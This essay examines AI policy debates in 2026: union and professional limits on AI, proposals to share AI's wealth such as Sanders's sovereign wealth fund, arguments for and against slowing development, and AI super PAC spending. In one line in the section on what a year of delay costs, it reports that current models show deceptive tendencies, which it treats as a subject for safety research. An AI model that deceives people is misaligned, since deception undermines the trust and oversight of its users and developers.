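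The norm of disclosing AI use is spreading, but unevenly. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports a share of only 4 percent in April. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie read 152 new papers in two fields in mid-September. In 53 of them the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, but 85 had no statement, so readers could not tell whether the authors had used it. The publisher Springer plans to make statements compulsory by the end of the year.

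### What gives each method its force

| Method | Why companies comply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | They lose money every day and cannot replace the strikers | Work that can move elsewhere, or that AI can do during the strike |
| Contract clause | The union can enforce it through arbitration | Companies that never signed |
| Lawsuit | Damages grow with the number of works copied | Copies bought legally; training in another country |
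| Driver requirement | It binds every company in the state | A governor's veto; routes in other states |
| Professional norm | They want the profession's cooperation and good opinion | Companies that can do without either |

A union has to win limits on AI before AI can do the work well. In 2023 no AI model could write a script that a studio would want to film, so the studios gave up little when they promised not to count AI output as writing. They would give up more by making a similar promise today. The writers', actors' and dockworkers' contracts all expire in 2030. If AI can do most of a writer's work by then, a strike may cost the studios much less than it did in 2023.

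A professional norm depends even more on whether the other side needs cooperation. OpenAI can publish without a journal, so a refusal from a publisher such as Springer would not stop it. It listed only itself as the author of a paper on a geometry problem, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), although most publishers follow a rule that AI tools cannot be authors. OpenAI may not have broken that rule, since a company is not a tool, but it did not give any human the credit that the Leiden signatories want humans to have.

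### Insiders, customers and newcomers

Economists have long objected that all such limits protect the people already in a trade and leave everyone else to pay. Importers pay for extra dockworkers and pass on some of the cost to shoppers. A copyright license that a rich lab can afford may keep a new company out. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a related point in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that although finding a ship's longitude once took great skill, nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

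The history of the docks supports part of this objection. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and protected registered members from layoffs. Most of those men did well, but far fewer dock jobs remained for their sons.

Defenders of limits can reasonably reply that limits help newcomers, at least in skilled work. Beginners learn by doing the simpler tasks, which are often the first that AI takes over. An employer who automates those tasks saves money at once, but the resulting shortage of experts hurts the whole trade years later. Each employer has little reason to keep training people whom a rival may hire, so a common rule can help. The mathematicians' concern for students is an example. But M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out in the same pair of responses that universities themselves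 taught young mathematicians to maximize their output. Protecting students would therefore also mean changing how departments hire.

Requiring labs to get consent before using people's work needs a different defense. If a lab uses a novelist's book without paying her, its customers' low prices come partly at her expense. A license fee may raise those prices, but so does paying for electricity, which people don't consider protectionism.

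The objection is strongest against rules that require workers who are no longer needed. If driverless trucks prove safer, requiring a driver would raise freight prices indefinitely and might lead to more deaths. Paying displaced drivers directly would be cheaper and would let shippers use the driverless trucks. But the Teamsters have no obvious way to obtain that payment. They can strike against a trucking company that employs their members, but not against a software company that has never employed a driver.

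## The case for sharing AI's wealth

Congress could tax AI companies to pay truck drivers and anyone else who loses work to AI. Sanders, Trump and the heads of several AI labs have shown interest in sharing the industry's gains with the public. They disagree about how large the share should be, whether people should get cash or ownership, and whether the public should gain any power over the companies.

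The usual argument for sharing AI's wealth is that as AI takes over work, income moves from wages to the people who own companies and machines, and most people own very little of either. A second argument is that the labs trained their models on knowledge the public produced, so the public should receive part of the proceeds.

### Wages, owners and public knowledge

Suppose a firm earns $100, pays $60 of it in wages and keeps $40. It then replaces half its staff with an AI service that costs $10. Wages fall to $30, the AI company gets $10, and the firm's owners keep $60. If the whole economy did this, the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits, would fall from 60 percent to little more than 30.

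But if rival firms buy the same AI service, competition may push them to cut prices until customers get most of the $20 the owners gained. The dismissed workers may also find other jobs, as most did after earlier waves of automation. This step is therefore a forecast of how much human work AI can replace. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) cites economists whose scenarios range from modest growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse.

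A falling labor share would also strain government budgets. The US taxes labor more heavily than capital, so Anthropic expects the tax system to capture a shrinking share of the economy just as more people need support. OpenAI has warned that this could put Social Security and Medicaid at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026).

The claim about ownership has much better support. The richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all company shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Total wealth is less concentrated, because many families own a home but few shares. But shares would gain the most if companies needed fewer workers.

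The weakest argument for sharing AI's wealth is that the models were built on public knowledge. Sanders often quotes Altman as saying that AI models learned from humanity's collective experience and knowledge. That may mean the labs owe something, but it doesn't settle how much or to whom. Engineers and novelists also learn from what others wrote, and nobody asks them for half their income in return. The labs also paid for chips, electricity and researchers. If the debt is for training text, the people who wrote it have the best claim to payment, and many of them are not American. A payment to every American makes more sense as a response to lost wages and concentrated ownership, which would be just as serious if the labs had licensed every book.

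Someone could accept all of this and still see no need for a new institution, because taxes already give the public a share of company profits. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, who responded to talk of government stakes with "JUST. TAX. THEM." The harder question is whether people need to own part of the AI companies or could safely live on taxes from them.

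### Cash or control

Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, take up that question in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. They use AGI to mean AI and robots that could do nearly all human work. They compare what the state might do with tax revenue, leaving aside how much it collects. They think the main proposals differ mostly in how much control they give people over capital, the companies and equipment that produce income.

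Under a universal basic income, citizens' only power over companies is to vote for the politicians who tax and regulate them. With a public wealth fund, the government can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital gives each person income-producing assets of their own, so people can vote their shares and receive dividends without going through the state. Trammell and Ho even consider giving each citizen a "kill switch" for some piece of valuable equipment, though they acknowledge that this might sound cartoonish. They argue that workers can now withhold their labor by striking, and that people who no longer work would have no comparable power.

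Democracy and the welfare state may have grown partly out of workers' usefulness. Industry brought workers together in cities, and employers needed them to read, both of which made it easier for them to organize. If robots did all the work, people living on a basic income would have to trust the state to keep paying.

The best reply, also from Trammell and Ho, is that every rich country already pays large sums to people whose labor it does not value highly, above all the elderly. That is somewhat reassuring, but most workers expect to be old one day and so have a selfish reason to protect pensions, while the owners of robots would not expect to need a basic income.

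Trammell and Ho think the state might do better to give people shares than to give them cash and let them buy shares if they want control. Many people given cash would save too little, and a large fund can buy into private companies that small investors cannot invest in. Widespread ownership may also protect people who own nothing, because it makes it harder for a few rich owners to dominate politics.

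### How the proposals work

A basic income is the easiest of these proposals to run, because nobody has to prove that AI took their job. For the same reason, much of the money goes to people who have lost nothing. A later government can also cut the payment.

With free public services, the government would provide basics such as food and housing as well as schools and health care. Norway and Sweden provide many services, but not free food and housing for everyone. Services protect people better than cash when prices rise, because people in free apartments don't face rent increases. But officials have to decide what everybody needs, and some people get little from the services provided, as a nurse who works nights in the countryside would from a free bus.

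Universal basic capital has already begun in a small way. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 through 2028. If the money grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. Accounts like these take decades to matter, and people who need money may sell their shares as soon as they can. A rule against selling prevents that, but it also stops them from using the money for needs such as rent.

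Alaska has run a public wealth fund financed by oil income since 1976. The fund now holds more than $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to Sanders's summary of his bill. Norway's much larger oil fund helps pay for public services instead. Politicians can be tempted to spend such a fund early or steer its investments toward favored companies.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who decides |
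|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers | Everyone, in cash | Legislators, who can change the amount |
| Free public services | Taxpayers | People who use the services | Government agencies |
| Universal basic capital | Taxpayers, or companies that give up shares | Each person, in assets | Each owner, within any limits on selling |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that give up shares | Citizens, in dividends or services | The fund's managers and whoever appoints them |
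| Windfall clause | A company with enormous profits | Whomever the company names, possibly worldwide | The company, unless a contract binds it |

The first four need money or shares, and one possible source is a tax on AI use. Anthropic mentions levies on computing, revenue or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Labs already count tokens to bill their customers, so a token tax would be easy to collect. But it would tax AI that helps with a diagnosis at the same rate as AI that replaces a clerk, and it would raise the price of cheap models by a larger percentage than the price of expensive ones.

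In 2017 Bill Gates proposed taxing a robot much like the worker it replaces. Officials would then have to decide what counts as a robot, and software such as the spreadsheet, which replaced many bookkeepers, would be a hard case. Taxes on corporate income and capital gains avoid that problem because they apply to profits of any kind. But companies can move profits abroad, and shareholders can postpone capital gains tax by not selling.

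In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. For example, a company might promise half of its annual profits above 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. If it earned $2 trillion, it would give away $400 billion. No company has ever earned that much, so the promise is easy to make, but the company might try to escape it once keeping it became expensive. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest to go to its nonprofit. It dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead. A windfall clause would therefore need to be a contract that an outsider could enforce.

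### Sanders's fund

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced in June 2026, would take half the shares of every large AI company for the public. According to his summary of the bill, companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would have 90 days to hand over the shares. Smaller companies would owe the same once they reached that threshold.

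Sanders would tax stock because he considers it far more valuable than profits, he told the Senate (Thomson Reuters). This is a good answer to Bankston, at least for now. OpenAI's documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so a tax on its profits would have raised nothing that year. But its shares are already valuable because investors expect profits later.

Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent of its value each year. The annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American if the government spent all of it on direct payments. For the fund to start with $7 trillion, the companies involved would have to be worth $14 trillion altogether. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 6 percent of that total.

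In the summary, Sanders does not explain where the cash for the payments would come from. Young AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years. The remaining shares could still be worth more than the original holding, but the public would have fewer votes.

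Those votes are the most radical part of the bill. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would use them to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. One member would represent labor and another would be an expert in AI safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, the government would also get seats on company boards. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but would need support from some private shareholders to pass one of its own.

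The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's solvency. These goals will sometimes conflict, for example when a company could raise its share price by selling software that replaces accountants. Sanders said in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. His fund is therefore partly meant to restrain AI, unlike most other plans to share its wealth.

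The bill would also give companies such as Google 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. AT&T needed about two years to break itself up after it agreed to do so in 1982, and its local and long-distance telephone lines were easier to tell apart. Google's AI is harder to separate because the company uses it in its search engine, maps and advertising.

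Sanders makes his idea sound more widely accepted than it is. He writes that Anthropic also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, but on the page of policy ideas he links to, Anthropic warns that the proposals do not necessarily represent its own positions. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. If it did pass, companies or shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service. A court would have to decide whether a demand for half a company is a tax or a seizure of property for which the government must pay.

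### Altman, Musk and OpenAI's fund

Altman was for years the best-known supporter of basic income in the technology industry, and he put $14 million into a study of cash payments. On 30 April 2026 he told The Atlantic that he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He said a fixed payment could be useful but would not be enough once AI upset the balance between labor and capital. He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

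Sam Altman's position changed gradually. In 2021 he suggested that large companies give a public fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. If the public kept all of those shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. By 2024, according to TechSpot, he was talking about "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a portion of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away.

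Ownership has an advantage over a fixed payment because its value grows if AI companies do. It also gives the public a reason to want OpenAI to succeed, which is in Altman's interest.

Musk has called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best remedy for unemployment caused by AI. A basic income covers necessities, while Musk expects AI to make society rich enough for everyone to live well. Trammell and Ho point out that the two might be the same policy, since a basic income set at a fixed percentage of national income would become a high one as the economy grew. But Musk's version would not give recipients shares or votes, and he named no tax to pay for it in the sentence quoted above.

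In April 2026, OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Spreading the investments makes sense because, if competition among labs keeps AI cheap, much of the profit may go to banks and drug companies that use it well.

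The paper is vague about who would pay into the fund. OpenAI wrote that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to fill it. The passage on the fund gives the public no votes in any company. Tech Policy Press criticized the "vague mechanisms". OpenAI was more specific about taxes, suggesting higher ones on corporate income and on the capital gains of the rich, and possibly a tax related to automated labor, according to Fortune (2026). It also admitted that the gains from AI might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as quoted by The Decoder.

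OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls these ideas early and exploratory. OpenAI has since awarded grants to 14 outside projects that build on them, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

### Talks about a government stake

The federal government and OpenAI have discussed a public stake, but nobody has announced an agreement. Trump confirmed the talks to reporters on 5 June 2026 and said that a partnership with the public would be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). People in the industry had mentioned stakes of 1 to 5 percent.

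Early in July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake in the company. The idea was that other leading labs would do the same and the shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. As of July neither side had released any details, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

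Five percent of OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Even if several labs of similar size joined, the money would not replace anyone's wages. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the offer is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

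The timing added to their suspicion, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. The government would have become part owner of a company while ruling on its products. A general tax on profits also gives the government a reason to want companies to do well, but not a reason to favor one lab over its rivals.

The government's record as a shareholder is mixed. Its 9.9 percent stake in Intel, a chipmaker, had gained nearly 400 percent in less than a year. But when it took the stake, it gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier grant and to share in the profits, according to Fortune (2026). Some of its other stakes are in private companies that file no public reports. In March, accounts in Trump's name also began buying Intel shares. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust. A fund meant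 for the public would need stricter rules, and Sanders's bill includes ethics and conflict-of-interest standards for the commissioners.

### Amodei's conditional plan

Amodei would wait to see how much damage AI does to jobs before choosing the strongest remedies. In his June essay, he proposes starting with measures that keep people employed, such as tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paying job. If AI permanently reduces the need for human labor, he thinks many workers will probably need long-term income support. He mentions universal capital accounts and a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

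His company's framework, published with the essay, links each response to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training and incentives to retain staff |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, and help for people who have used theirs up |
| Above historical peaks | Research on basic income, AI wealth funds, worker ownership and new taxes |

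The capital accounts come first because they need time to grow. Anthropic wants to extend the government's accounts for children to young adults and to workers in jobs that AI threatens, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic admits the accounts cannot make up for jobs that disappear soon.

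Anthropic is much less committed to the policies in the bottom row, writing that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It promises to pay its fair share but names no amount. A critic could fairly complain that Anthropic is most precise about the measures that would cost it least. Waiting for better evidence is still sensible for a permanent program that might turn out to be unnecessary, but it risks leaving Congress to create new taxes and a payment system during the worst unemployment in American history.

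The unemployment rate could also be a poor warning signal, because a translator who now corrects machine translations for half her old pay still counts as employed. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages and the share of national income that goes to workers too, although unemployment remains its main trigger.

### When the companies do badly, or too well

Public income from AI shares would rise and fall with the market. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) described American share prices as historically high and warned that a speculative bubble could burst. Sanders replies that AI companies, rather than the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if those shares lost half their value, the $1,000 payment would fall to $500.

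A better reply from supporters is that owning shares in AI companies partly insures workers against losing their jobs to AI. If AI replaces a great many workers, the shares will probably be worth far more, and if it disappoints, most people will keep their jobs and will not much miss the payment. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers but competition leaves AI companies with little profit, which is another reason to invest more widely than Sanders proposes.

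Conservatives worry that the government would not let its own companies fail. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) calls this combination of control and incentives a recipe for disaster. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want that kind of insurance. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies, but a later Congress could still rescue them with other money.

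A successful plan to share AI's wealth could also give voters a reason to oppose safety rules, since a rule that delayed a profitable model would slightly reduce every household's check. Alaskans likewise have good reason to think about their dividend when they vote on oil. A diversified fund or a basic income paid from general taxes weakens this effect, because neither depends so heavily on a few labs.

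### Investment and flight

Critics of the Sanders bill also expect it to discourage investment. Sanders describes the tax as one-time, and for an existing company it might be. But someone starting a company next year would know that the government will take half of it once it reaches $200 million in AI sales. Because a company with $199 million would owe nothing, a founder near the threshold might stop growing the company or split it in two. Even a company that loses money could owe half its shares, because the threshold is based on receipts, not profits, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out.

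Amodei thinks AI could make the economy grow so fast that the usual conflict between growth and equality becomes much less important. If he is right, governments could tax AI companies heavily and the economy would still grow fast. But that supports taxing the gains when they arrive more than it supports taking half of a company that has yet to make a profit. People who want AI to slow down may not mind if investors become more cautious.

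Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. Alaska and Norway could build their funds on oil partly because oil deposits can't move, but AI researchers can leave. Sanders's bill would continue to tax a company that moved if Americans still managed it from the United States, or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. It could not tax a new company that former employees started in Toronto.

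Public ownership has an advantage over an annual tax because a company can avoid next year's tax by leaving, but it cannot take back shares that the public already owns. Trammell and Ho count this in favor of wealth funds and personal accounts. It also means that a government has only one good chance to take a large stake, and that investors will try to leave before it does.

### People in other countries

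Sanders argues that AI rests on the knowledge of all humanity, but his fund would pay only Americans. OpenAI also focuses on the United States in its paper, though it concedes that the solutions must ultimately be global. Anthropic notes that only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection, which means many governments could not easily deliver payments even if they had the money.

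Other countries can claim some of AI's wealth themselves. Once the labs sell shares to the public, foreign wealth funds can buy them, as Norway's fund has done with other American technology companies. A government can also tax the AI services that its residents buy. Neither option helps much where AI replaces exports. If an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with an AI model, the workers lose their wages, but the bank buys the AI service in the United States, so the Philippine government has no sale to tax. A windfall clause could send money to the Philippines, but only if a lab had named Filipinos as recipients and earned enough for its promise to apply.

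## The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown form two groups that agree on little else. The first includes the Trump administration and many technology investors, who think AI will do so much good that delaying it would lead to deaths and financial losses. The second is mostly academics who think the campaigners have misdescribed the danger. Some of them expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary laws to handle it, and others say the harms that matter are those existing systems already cause. Most of this group want more regulation of some kind, and few are sympathetic to the industry.

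### Too valuable to delay

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". According to Chicago Booth's podcast *Capitalisn't*, he has also said that technology leaders backed Trump because of how the Biden administration wanted to regulate AI.

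Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, puts the administration first among the groups opposing a slowdown and says it is worried about economic growth. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggests that fears about AI are overblown and "becoming a panic".

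The administration has not always acted on this view. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Even officials who came to office opposing AI rules have therefore decided that some delays are worthwhile.

### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of humanity. Suppose superintelligence would prevent some share of these deaths, and a one-year delay would make it less likely to kill everyone. If every life now in existence counts equally, the delay saves more lives than it costs when

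reduction in the risk of everyone dying > 0.75 percentage points × share of deaths AI would prevent.

If AI would prevent all deaths, a year's delay has to cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If it would prevent half of them, 0.38 points is enough.

If the risk is 10 percent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, and the delay is worthwhile even if AI would have prevented every death. If the risk is 5 percent, which is close to the median estimate among AI researchers, the same work lowers it by half a point, and the delay is worthwhile only if AI would prevent fewer than two thirds of deaths. If the risk is 1 percent, the delay is worthwhile only if AI would prevent fewer than about 13 percent of deaths.

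Nobody knows what share of deaths AI would prevent. New drugs would still need trials, and some people die for lack of treatments that already exist, such as the roughly 600,000 a year who die of malaria. People would also keep today's AI during a delay, so the share should include only deaths that need a stronger model to prevent. But even if AI took 20 years to cure most diseases, starting a year later would still make every cure a year late.

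The other unknown is how much safer a year of delay would make AI. If it would make AI no safer, any delay would lead to deaths for no benefit. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because the models of 2026 have deceptive tendencies and other faults that researchers can study and that earlier models barely had.

### Risky surgery

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI in the first place. In the 2026 paper he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it with a probability x of killing everyone immediately therefore raises life expectancy if

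(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The answer depends heavily on curing old age. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

Bostrom's first model compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and most campaigners want neither. His later models are more useful because they estimate how long to wait. In these models, the best delay is usually under ten years. It is shortest when safety research is very fast, because most of the risk is soon removed, or very slow, because waiting then reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so he often favors building it quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

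His models exaggerate the harm of a short delay. They use a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which is the rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live. The true rate is 0.75 percent, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged. With the true rate, the best delays would be somewhat longer.

Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later may also support a pause fairly soon. Amodei wants extra time now because the latest models are finally worth studying, and Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing once the system exists. They differ over whether the models of 2026 are close enough to superintelligence for lessons from studying them to apply to it.

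### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today, but human extinction would also prevent all future births. Suppose another 100 billion people would otherwise be born, somewhat fewer than have lived so far. Extinction would then end or prevent about 108 billion lives, while a year's delay would still lead to at most 62 million deaths. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.06 percentage points, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. With a trillion future people, 0.006 points would be enough.

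Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people matter morally, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. But waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligence might help prevent. On that view, a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than it increases the danger from other sources.

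Many people reject this way of counting, because a person who never exists has lost nothing. They may still care a great deal about their grandchildren, and that alone would justify a longer wait than Bostrom's models suggest.

### Growth alone is a weak reason to hurry

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and works out how long people should keep using it. As they get richer, another 10 percent matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year, because 10 percent growth divided by 1 percent risk is ten. Jones estimates that a year of life is currently worth about six times annual consumption.

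How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would face a 33 percent chance of extinction and, if they survived, end up about 55 times richer. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when the total risk of extinction would be about 4 percent.

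Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk in Jones's model rises a great deal if AI also reduces ordinary mortality. The case for speed therefore rests mainly on medicine. AI's most famous results of 2026 were in mathematics. They make faster medical research more plausible, but medical treatments, unlike proofs, have to be tested in clinical trials.

### What the economy could lose

The more immediate worry is that a slowdown would cause a recession. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American investment in AI will reach about $600 billion in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of GDP. Six large technology companies have also promised nearly $1.5 trillion in purchases, much of it for AI. *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (Dayen, 2026) describes this investment as the only thing holding up the wider economy.

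But the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere, as Yglesias (2026) argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*. An electrician who isn't wiring a data center can wire a hospital, though that job might start later or be in another state.

A fall in share prices is probably the bigger danger. Axios reported that about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI. If those shares lost a quarter of their value, the market would fall by about 10 percent, and richer households would spend less. This is a good reason to avoid a sudden halt but a weak argument against pacing development, since the labs could keep selling the models they have.

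### Who gains from the rules

Sacks also objects that Amodei's plan is regulatory capture, a criticism that critics on the left partly share. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps out new ones. A license to build AI could have this effect. If complying cost $20 million a year, a lab with $40 billion in sales would hardly notice, but a start-up with a budget of $10 million could not afford it.

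*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks as calling these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he also objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. He has a point about that number, which the Sanders and Casar bill uses. But a higher threshold would spare most small companies, and Amodei wants his rules to apply only at or near the frontier. The drawback, as safety advocates point out, is that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

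Sacks does not object if the labs slow down on their own. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and the agreement he recommends might break that law.

He would rely on product liability instead of government approval, so that companies pay for the harm their products cause. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a broader case for letting judges adapt existing law to new technology, because legislators forecast badly and lobbyists can capture early rules. Liability works well for common, limited harms but badly for a catastrophe, because the damages can exceed everything a company owns and no court can compensate the dead. Liability is also compatible with government approval,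 and Amodei's November outline would keep companies open to lawsuits even if they obeyed the new rules.

Companies may have other reasons to advertise danger. A lab that warns its product could take over the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) argues that a moratorium could also help labs cut their losses. He thinks they lose more money with each generation of models but cannot stop building, because customers would leave for a rival's better model. If the government stopped every lab at once, each could save the cost of the next model and keep selling its last one.

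Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, replied to such accusations in September that a pause does not fit the pattern of regulatory capture. Captured rules normally protect leading companies from newcomers, whereas a pause would block the leaders' own next products and could give slower rivals time to catch up. His colleague Tyler Cowen agrees, and argues in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026) that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI.

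Tabarrok's argument defeats the accusation about newcomers, but not Doctorow's accusation of a cartel. Cartel members do restrict their own output, because they gain when the others do too. Events since September count somewhat against Doctorow. Anthropic postponed a training run and OpenAI shelved a model without any promise that rivals would follow, and no cartel member gains from holding back alone. But those delays were short, and a binding law would be a better test of both theories. Sacks's worry about licensing has become more relevant in 2026 because Congress now has bills before it, and small companies have good reason to check the thresholds in them closely.

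### What AI money bought in 2026

If the large labs all wanted licensing to shut out competitors, they would presumably support candidates who promised it. In the 2026 elections, AI money went to both sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.)

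Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. By June, groups that favored safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, and groups that opposed them had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

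Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. Federal filings showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure includes money raised by nonprofit groups, which probably explains part of the difference.

Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. Leading the Future and its allies did poorly in the closest races:

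| Race | Spending on Leading the Future's side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |
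| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |

Bores's defeat in New York gained the AI industry little. He had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Graham's opponent attacked her over the industry's money, calling her "Data Center Darline".

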